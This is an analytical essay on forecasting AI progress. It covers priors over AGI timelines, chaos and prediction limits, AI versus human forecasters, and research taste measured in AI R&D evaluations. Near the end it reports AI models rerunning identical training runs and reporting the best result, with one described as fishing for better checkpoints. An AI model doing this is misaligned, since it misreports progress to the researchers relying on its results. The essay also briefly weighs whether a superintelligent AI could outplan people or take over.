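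If the annual chance of success starts at 1 in 300, Davidson's central figure, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Someone who already expected a long search learns little from its first decades. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of what AI systems could do, so his figures are a starting point for someone who has seen none of the progress before or since.

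### What counts as a trial

Besides a year, Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far, measured in researcher-years, and as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. With these two definitions, his central estimates for 2036 were 8% and 15%, because both quantities were growing quickly. He gave the three definitions equal weight.

This choice is decisive when estimating how much a research speedup helps. Suppose a field has worked at a constant pace for 64 years and then works ten times as fast for the next 16, while training compute grows as it would have anyway. Assume also that, without the speedup, every version gives a 4% chance of success over those 16 years.

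| What counts as a trial | Chance with a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A year of work at the old pace | 31% |
| A 1% increase in total work so far | 20% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 4% |

In the first and last rows, a speedup has no benefit by definition. Past failures can't show which row is right, because before the speedup, years and work accumulated together. A forecaster who chooses calendar years has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that research speed is irrelevant.

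Davidson rejected the version in the second row. In a growing field, it would concentrate the probability in a short period, and even a thousand years of failure would not make the forecaster less confident of success in the next year. He also proposed a way to convert research into equivalent compute. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44, while total AI research had roughly doubled. On that basis, one doubling of research was worth about 5.5 doublings of training compute, so faster research would matter even to someone who measures progress in compute. This assumes that research produced the whole gain, but some of it may have come from having more compute for experiments.

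Another doubt is whether the chance of success per trial stays constant. In the comments on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, one reader objected that the inventors of ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying. In this view, an invention has almost no chance until its prerequisites exist, and then soon becomes nearly inevitable. Another reader replied that Thomas Edison had tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, any of which might have worked.

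Each description could be true of a different stage. Speed clearly helps at Edison's stage. At the earlier stage, speed helps if the researchers' own work supplies the missing prerequisites, but not if they have to wait for another industry to supply them.

A research speedup can be more valuable when reaching a goal by a deadline requires several separate breakthroughs. Davidson calculated that if AGI required three independent advances, each pursued without success for 64 years, Laplace's rule would give less than a 1% chance of achieving all three by 2036. If each trial is a year of work at the old pace, a tenfold speedup raises that chance to 36%, more than 40 times as high. The gain is large because the speedup makes each advance more likely, and the three improvements multiply. Real advances are probably not independent, which would make the gain smaller.

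### Estimating the distance

Some forecasters try to estimate D directly. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson measured the distance in effective compute. His best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much as training an AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. One advantage of this scale is that forecasters can track progress along it. When distance is measured this way, the relevant speed is the progress multiplier rather than labour uplift.

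*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) also divides distance by speed, for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. It estimates how many years human researchers would need to cross each gap in AI capability without AI help or more training compute, then divides by a progress multiplier that rises along the way. For the last gap, from an AI vastly better than any human at AI research to one vastly better at everything, the median estimate was 95 human years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million.

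Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the multiplier to rise from 250 to 2,000 across this gap. At 250, the median estimate of 95 years shrinks to less than five months. Even at 2,000, an estimate of a million years shrinks only to 500 years. The forecast therefore put superintelligence about a year after AI that could outperform the best human coders, but its 80% interval extended beyond 2100. They acknowledged that the estimates relied heavily on intuition, and they replaced the model in December 2025.

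In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared recent forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. The least accurate were the public and superforecasters, the latter being the people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

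| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
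| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Forecasters erred in both directions. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 looked too high, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reported that in another survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, but the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after six years at a survey of 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones and judged their expectations "just right"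 overall.

Forecasters who get a date wrong can't tell from the miss alone whether they misjudged the distance or the speed, because the date depends on the ratio of the two. Todd attributed many of his errors to speed. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how steady progress appears in test scores, where going from 10% to 20% can be as small a step as 2% to 4%. Better reasoning and a few months of data let him correct both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved, so that part of the uncertainty was reducible.

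The forecasting error in mathematics looks more like a misjudgment of how far away the goal was. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-level problem by the end of 2027. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a wait of about 29 years, but it lasted 21 months. Their estimate was about 17 times too long, a larger factor than the tenfold speedups people argue about.

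These misses are weak evidence about more distant goals. Several of them share one cause, the faster trend after 2024, so they count for less than the same number of independent tests. Also, overestimating the distance to one milestone doesn't show that the next is close. If forecasters have overestimated every distance by the same factor, correcting for it brings all their dates forward, but a tenfold speedup still divides the remaining wait by ten.

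Overconfidence about D matters more for the value of a speedup. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for 90% confidence intervals on future AI progress. On a question about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right. Someone who confines D to two factors of ten, when it could lie anywhere across four, will expect a tenfold speedup within that range to add 50 percentage points to the chance of reaching the goal, when it adds 25. Outside that range, they will expect the speedup to add nothing.

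## Where does prediction reach a limit that no skill can pass?

Todd's forecasts improved once he had better reasoning and a few more months of data. Both help much less in a chaotic system. Even if its rules are simple and deterministic, nobody can measure its starting point perfectly, and the measurement error grows exponentially until the forecast is useless.

Let δ₀ be the initial error and λ the rate at which errors grow, so that after time t the error is about δ₀e^(λt). If a forecast is useful only while its error stays below Δ, it remains useful for a time

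T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The forecast horizon is the time before errors in measuring the starting point grow too large for the forecast to be useful. If errors grow exponentially at rate λ, measuring the starting point ten times as precisely extends the horizon by ln(10)/λ, or about 3.3 times as long as an error takes to double. If errors double every day, that adds about 3.3 days, whether the horizon was two days or twenty.

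AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, analyzed an example from pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from its neighbours. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance db. Because the disk is curved, the tilt of the surface where the ball lands changes by dθ = db/(R cos θ), where θ is the angle at which the ball strikes. The bounce doubles this difference, so over the distance L the actual and intended paths spread apart by 2L dθ, or at least (2L/R) db. Since 2L/R is 5, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

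An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at a disk's centre could miss the disk.

| Error at launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.01 mm | 4.7 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |

Each tenfold gain in precision adds 1.4 bounces to the forecast. That is a large improvement for a player accurate to a millimetre, but it extends the forecast by only 14% for a machine already accurate to a nanometre. Faster calculation adds no bounces, because the geometry is easy and a computer that runs ten times as fast reaches the same 12-bounce forecast sooner.

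Quantum mechanics allows much better than atomic precision for an object as heavy as a pinball, contrary to what AI Impacts held. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a forecast of about 22 bounces, although heat and the roughness of the disks would probably spoil it long before that. But going from 12 bounces to 22 would take a launch about ten million times as precise, so AI Impacts' argument still holds.

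### From pinball to the value of intelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argued in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. In 1814 Laplace had imagined an intellect for which nothing would be uncertain, but it knew every force and every position in nature. A machine with only approximate knowledge would face a low limit on its performance at some tasks, even if its thinking ability were unlimited. Heninger and Johnson thought chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate.

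The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path is not. Nobody can say today whether it will rain on a given day next July, but July's average rainfall is fairly easy to estimate. In some systems, though, the averages also drift unpredictably.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), made a similar argument about planning. They expected forecasting errors to rise as people look further ahead, until even the best method does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Sophisticated methods have their biggest advantage at middle distances. They concluded that AI would be much more useful as an engineer, whose designs can be tested on their merits, than as a chief executive, whose strategy may take years to judge.

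Barak and Edelman cited scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence that processing information is not the key to leadership. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and medical doctors 1.2 above, yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information were the key, Barak and Edelman argued, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. This argument is flawed because it would also imply that processing information is not the key to medicine, since doctors also score far below that level. The scores also reflect whom companies choose as leaders, so they are poor evidence of what abilities beyond the human range would add.

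A general tendency towards diminishing returns doesn't rule out a win for an AI because, as one reader objected, the AI needs to find only one long-term strategy with a decisive advantage. But it would also have to recognise that strategy in advance, and chaos makes that difficult.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that in many important tasks, most of the remaining error is unavoidable and trained people are already close to the limit. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software.

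Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that a limit on prediction may lie far above human ability, so we can't conclude from chaos alone that people are close to it. In the pinball example, a player accurate to a millimetre can predict ten fewer bounces than atomic precision would allow.

### Steering instead of predicting

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict a long series of bounces. AI Impacts explained that professionals mostly keep the ball away from the disks. They catch it on a flipper, aim at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers, and repeat. Similarly, a skilled agent can often keep to the predictable parts of a system.

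An agent that can intervene along the way doesn't need a long forecast either. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm before each correction and never get much larger. If the player could correct it only every fourth bounce, the error would reach about 6 cm, too much for the corrections to be useful. Reacting four times as fast can therefore make a hopeless task easy, which is far more than a proportional gain. Extra speed may achieve almost nothing if corrections are still too infrequent to keep the error small.

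But the player needs some way to influence the outcome. A meteorologist can't steer a storm back on course, and an election forecaster usually can't, and shouldn't, influence voters.

### How close are the best human forecasters to the limit?

Forecasting contests provide a direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where one means that the event happened and zero that it didn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance p, given the available information, and the forecaster states a probability q, the expected score is

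p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Better judgement can reduce the second term to zero, but it can't reduce the first. For a fair coin, even a perfect forecaster has an average score of 0.25. New information can reduce the first term by moving p closer to zero or one, as a late poll may do before an election.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions that nobody can answer yet, where lower scores are better. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model in its sample. A forecaster who gave every favoured outcome a 91% chance, and was right 91% of the time, would also score about 0.081. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' score is unavoidable. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested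 that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions often require judgement about one-off events.

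However, the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute acknowledged that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison set improving AI systems against a fixed human score. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

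Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions. To compare the two teams, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, and multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average scores below. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

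| Season | Bot team's score | Extra probability professionals typically gave the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The percentages in the last column are relative, so 22% means a probability 1.22 times as high. The summer gap was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. The bot team consisted of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, so having more bots didn't make up for including weaker ones.

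A critic wrote in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that events had falsified Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, or soon would. These results don't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what happens after AI matches human forecasters. If people are near the limit, AI scores should level off around the human level, but if much more can be predicted, they should keep improving. The small change between spring and summer 2026 fits either view.

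Market prices are a tougher standard than individual experts because they pool many traders' information. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none had demonstrably beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This pattern would appear if people and machines faced the same limit, but also if forecasters mostly copied the price.

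Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with a company that builds AI forecasters, had doubted that AI was close to human performance but changed his mind during 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still rated AI's judgement below that of people, but wrote that in half an hour it could do research that would take him a week. If a week means 40 working hours, that is roughly an 80-fold speedup, and it has brought AI about level with the best human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the speed also has to make up for weaker judgement, but it suggests that accuracy rises much more slowly than the amount of analysis.

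### What a small edge is worth

Even if people are close to the limit, a slight advantage in prediction can bring large gains when it compounds. A gambler who makes 10,000 even-money bets, staking the best fixed fraction of current wealth each time, typically ends with about seven times the original money after winning 51% of the bets and about 3,000 times after winning 52%.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reported meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Luck is a poor explanation unless tens of thousands of people were trying something similar, because the chance of ever multiplying a stake 57,000-fold in a series of fair bets is at most 1 in 57,000. The number of people trying matters because those who win big are more likely to talk about it.

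Such profits are compatible with Dominus's finding. A trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, whereas forecasters on ForecastBench are scored on questions they didn't choose. A trader can also profit by being only slightly better than other traders, so the profits don't show that the future has become much more predictable.

### Is the two-week limit on weather forecasts real?

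Weather is the standard example of chaos, and meteorologists have long put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. Heninger and Johnson noted that short-range forecasts had improved at a roughly steady rate. They guessed that the exponentially increasing difficulty of the problem had offset exponential growth in computing power, as the horizon formula would lead one to expect.

The supposed two-week limit is stricter than the formula, which lets the horizon grow indefinitely as measurements improve. Meteorologists believe that errors in the atmosphere grow faster at smaller scales, so each improvement in measurement extends the horizon by less than the last. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, halving each time, the total gain could never exceed eight days.

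Weather forecasters in 2022 had clearly not reached the limit of prediction. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a Google DeepMind machine-learning model trained on past weather records. The model beat the most accurate conventional system of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The improvement came from learning more from existing data, without new instruments.

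Vonich and Hakim then used GraphCast to test the limit itself in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). They compared 732 forecasts for 2020 with the weather that followed, calculated how a small change to each starting value would affect the error, adjusted the values to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The final adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather data, but they reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of forecasts tuned over a longer period, the error at 15 days was about the same as an ordinary forecast's error at five days, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days.

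No forecaster could have made these adjustments at the time, because they require knowing the outcome. If they corrected real errors in the starting data, the result could show that better data would extend forecasts well past two weeks. But they might instead compensate for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim ran a different model, Pangu-Weather, from the same adjusted starting values, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

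Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakened the case further. They left the starting data alone and adjusted the model to fit each period of weather. This reduced error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the data. Letting the model's adjustments change from day to day raised the reduction to 87%, but with that much freedom, a method can fit the particular weather that occurred without learning anything about the atmosphere. They said they were now less certain that their 30-day result showed a longer natural limit.

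They also tried accepting a change to the starting data only if it improved both models' forecasts. Pangu-Weather's average improvement over ten days rose from 14% to 21%, which suggests that part of the error is in the data, although the two models may share some faults. So better data would probably extend useful forecasts, but the evidence that it could extend them to a month is weak. Vonich and Hakim cite an earlier estimate that tenfold better starting data would extend the forecast horizon to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. Heninger and Johnson took the existing limit to be about ten days, so the tenfold improvement would make the horizon about 1.5 times as long.

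### How much of AI research is like this?

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values usually end with very different weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Nobody can predict those weights individually, but researchers rarely need to, because they care about overall performance, which usually differs much less between runs. Similarly, July's average rainfall can be predicted long in advance, though the rain on a particular day cannot. Predicting which of two training methods will work better can be hard too, but usually because researchers lack theory or data, not because an error multiplies at every step, as it does in pinball.

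Researchers can also see the result of one experiment before choosing the next, so they don't need to predict the results of 20 experiments in a row. Getting each result sooner lets them correct mistakes sooner.

Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people in software engineering and at least some parts of scientific discovery, where others can judge each piece of work as it appears. One reader replied that science also depends on long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of space, long before anyone could tell whether it would work. Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof.

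AI companies face decisions of this kind when they commit chips and staff to an approach for years. The outcome depends on rivals, regulators and customers as well as on the research, so predicting it is more like geopolitical forecasting than laboratory testing. Ten times as much analysis may improve such a decision only slightly. A company can rely less on the forecast by committing in shorter stages, if early results help predict the final one.

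## Can better judgement take the place of experiments?

A company that commits in short stages still has to choose which experiment to run at each stage. Research taste helps with that choice, as a good hunch helped in the search for the prize. If AI systems develop much better taste than people, they could speed up progress without running more experiments.

How fast a team learns depends on how many experiments it runs, how well it chooses them and how much it draws from each result. These factors multiply. If a team runs 20 experiments a month and one in ten is useful, it gets two useful results. It could get four by running 40 experiments, or by choosing them well enough that one in five is useful.

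Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI said the rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent and with more available compute, so it can't be attributed to the agent alone. Running more experiments usually requires more chips, while choosing better ones might require only thought, depending on where good judgement about experiments comes from.

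### Where research taste comes from

Researchers learn to judge which changes to a neural network are promising by watching experiments succeed and fail, whether their own or other people's. This judgement goes out of date, because each discovery changes what is worth trying next. On this view, experiments both produce new results and develop the judgement researchers use to choose the next experiment.

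A simple model shows what follows. Let T be the share of experiments that produce a useful finding. Each experiment teaches the team something, which raises T by an amount e. Each finding moves the field on, which makes a fraction k of the team's taste obsolete. An experiment produces T findings on average, so it also lowers T by k × T × T. Taste settles where the gain equals the loss:

T = √(e/k).

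If each experiment adds 0.001 to T and each finding makes 10% of taste obsolete, T settles at 0.1, meaning one experiment in ten is useful. This level doesn't depend on the number of experiments per month. A team with ten times as many chips makes findings ten times as fast, but its taste also becomes obsolete ten times as fast, so T settles at the same level. To double T permanently, the team would have to learn four times as much from each experiment.

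AI systems might get around this by studying old laboratory records and interviews with experienced researchers, though in the model the boost is temporary. If the records doubled T to 0.2, T would fall back to about 0.11 after another hundred experiments. AI systems could also share experience better than people do, since every copy can read every log, whereas a human researcher passes on only part of what they know. This would raise e, and the gain would last.

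A fast thinker with mediocre taste could also compensate by spending the equivalent of months planning each experiment. If planning means generating many proposals and picking the best, the returns diminish as steeply as they do for any best of n draws. Refining one proposal over many rounds may do better, but eventually the planner will have learned all it can from earlier results and will need new ones.

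Some evidence suggests that AI systems have started to learn from their own experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. But a board game is an easy case, because its rules don't change as players improve.

### What better judgement is worth

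Suppose a team has n ideas and enough chips to test only one of them at full scale. Let R be an idea's true value and Y the team's estimate of it, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If R and Y follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then an idea with an estimate of y has an average true value of ρy. The top-ranked idea's estimate is the best of n draws, so

expected true value of the top-ranked idea = ρ × (expected best of n draws).

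| Correlation ρ | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas | 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 1 (perfect judgement) | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

With 100 ideas, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the expected value from 0.75 to 1.25. Keeping ρ at 0.3 and generating 10,000 ideas increases it only to 1.16. A team with the weaker judgement would need about 40,000 ideas to reach 1.25.

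The expected result is proportional to the quality of judgement, ρ, so a 1% increase in ρ raises it by 1%, far more than a 1% increase in the number of ideas does. But ρ can't exceed one, so a team that starts at 0.3 can improve its expected result from a given set of ideas by at most a factor of 3.3.

If the team can test several ideas, fairly modest judgement can replace most of the experiments it would otherwise need. Suppose it can test ten of its 100 ideas and keep the best. If it picks the ten at random, the best is 1.5 standard deviations above average. If it picks the ten it ranks highest, the best is about 2.0 standard deviations above average when ρ is 0.3 and about 2.2 when ρ is 0.5. To do as well by testing at random, the team would need about 27 experiments in the first case and 48 in the second.

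The formula assumes a normal distribution. If errors of judgement have a heavier tail than the ideas' true values, the top-ranked idea in a very large set is probably just the most overrated, and generating more ideas can make the choice worse.

### The same effect in drug discovery

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses this kind of model to explain a puzzle in the drug industry. During the 1980s and 1990s, advances in chemistry let one chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Testing them became about ten times cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

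In the model, Y is a molecule's score on an early test, such as how tightly it binds to a protein, and R is how well it eventually works in patients. The company takes forward only molecules that score above a threshold, and a higher threshold means screening more molecules for each one that passes. Over much of the range examined, raising the correlation between Y and R by 0.1 improved the success rate of the chosen molecules more than screening ten times as many did. When the correlation was very low, extra screening barely improved the success rate.

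Several weaker tests were a poor substitute for one good test. In one example, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one successful drug for every 14 molecules screened. Using three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, required screening 70 molecules per success and still let through a larger share of failures.

Scannell and Bosley explain the puzzle with the hypothesis that the industry used up its good tests. A test that predicts results in patients soon leads to good treatments, after which companies have little reason to keep working on that disease. The remaining diseases are the ones without good tests. This hypothesis is hard to check because companies rarely know how well an early test correlates with the final outcome. Costs may also have risen because new drugs have to improve on the old ones. Whatever the history, the arithmetic shows how a field can become hundreds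 of times faster at generating and testing candidates without producing more successes for its money.

### How predictable are AI experiments?

Applying the formula to AI research requires an estimate of ρ. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of making a model ignore its safety training, and tested whether a language model could tell which had performed better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult related papers published before a cut-off date. It then picked the better performer in 77% of 1,585 later pairs.

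Twenty-five human experts also judged 45 of the harder pairs, all about language models, with five experts on each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while the AI system was right 64.4% of the time. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60%.

Under the normal model, the chance of ranking two ideas correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

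| Who predicted | Pairs ranked correctly | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, majority vote | 48.9% | about 0 |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | 0.31 |
| AI system, same 45 pairs | 64.4% | 0.44 |
| AI system, unpublished ideas | 63.6% | 0.41 |
| AI system, all 1,585 pairs | 77.0% | 0.75 |

The implied correlations are rough, because ideas that reach a published comparison aren't a random sample of what researchers consider. The comparison with human experts is also small: the AI system got 29 of 45 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each pair, less than most would spend before committing a month's work. The result for unpublished ideas is probably the best guide to real use, since those ideas can't have been in the system's training data. A ρ of about 0.4 would still save a team many experiments.

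Two results support the view that AI can learn research taste from existing records. Before training on past results, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. The scoring counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the ideas appeared in the opposite order, so some of its errors were inconsistency. Training on outcomes raised the score to 77%, but training on the model's own written reasoning left it at 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that small models trained on past outcomes matched or beat much larger general ones. Neither result shows how quickly that taste would go out of date.

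Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, came closest to measuring how much of the uncertainty can be removed. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments on four AI research tasks, along with the scores of earlier experiments in the same series, and asked them to predict the next score. They measured each error relative to the typical change between successive scores. Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61.

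To find out how much of that was chance, they reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with different random seeds. Even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average would have been off by about 0.21. The best models had removed roughly half of the difference between the naive error of 0.61 and that minimum. So about a third of the naive error was chance, AI judgement had removed another third, and the last third remained.

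Some of that last third may be chance too, because the reruns did not capture differences in how a programmer might implement the same description. The average error has also fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year. If that trend continues, models will not close 90% of the gap until late 2030.

### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

Predicting a score is only part of choosing experiments. TasteVal's main test measures the whole process on eight research tasks, which include selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested, called the "Researcher", describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100, a type of AI chip. Every Researcher gets the same coding AI and 40 hours of chip time, so the outcome should depend mostly on judgement.

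Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. A model's "compute multiplier" is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. A multiplier of two means that the model needed half as much chip time as the expert.

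Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This means that, on average, it needed about 17 hours of chip time to do what took the best expert 40. Each attempt cost $282, including the programmer and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert. This is direct evidence that judgement can replace experiments, at least on tasks like these.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

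The two trends can describe the same progress. Scores usually rise slowly late in a project, so even a small improvement takes a lot of chip time. Suppose each doubling of chip time adds 10 percentage points to an expert's score. A model that stays 10 points ahead throughout then reaches the expert's final score with half the chip time, a multiplier of two. As models approach the flat part of the expert's curve, their multiplier can rise rapidly even if their scores keep to the old trend. The three-month doubling therefore measures savings in chip time, not the quality of results.

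Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether longer deliberation helps. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, and its total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for that factor ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no benefit.

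Two other findings limit what the main result can support. On four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method, so models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts it was compared with had seen their scores. Also, none of the 540 final submissions that an AI grader classified contained a genuinely new component, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most of them combined known methods, perhaps because forty hours on one chip is too little for invention to help.

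### When nobody supplies the score

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task, in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of refining a trained model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Fable 5 made no improvement. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training.

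Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best result. This amounts to taking the best of n draws with a ρ of zero. The best of ten identical runs will appear about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, even though the method hasn't improved. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". TasteVal has a milder example of the same weakness. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

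Newer models whose training data included the human method did better, but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of these models by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried the right idea but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, so having a good idea didn't guarantee the judgement to persist with it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left even more to the AI. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate budget for chips. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model trained on tables of data could detect that new data differs from the old. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

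The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the authors had started with, so a lack of ideas wasn't the main problem. But the agents discarded these hypotheses after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither used half of its budget for running models. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

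In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the agents relied on early tests with a low correlation to the truth. A quick test on a small dataset takes little compute, but if it often rejects good ideas, running it faster only discards them sooner. The agents also seem to have trusted these tests too much. *rTaste* (2026), another study of research judgement, cites evidence that coding agents are overconfident about their own success.

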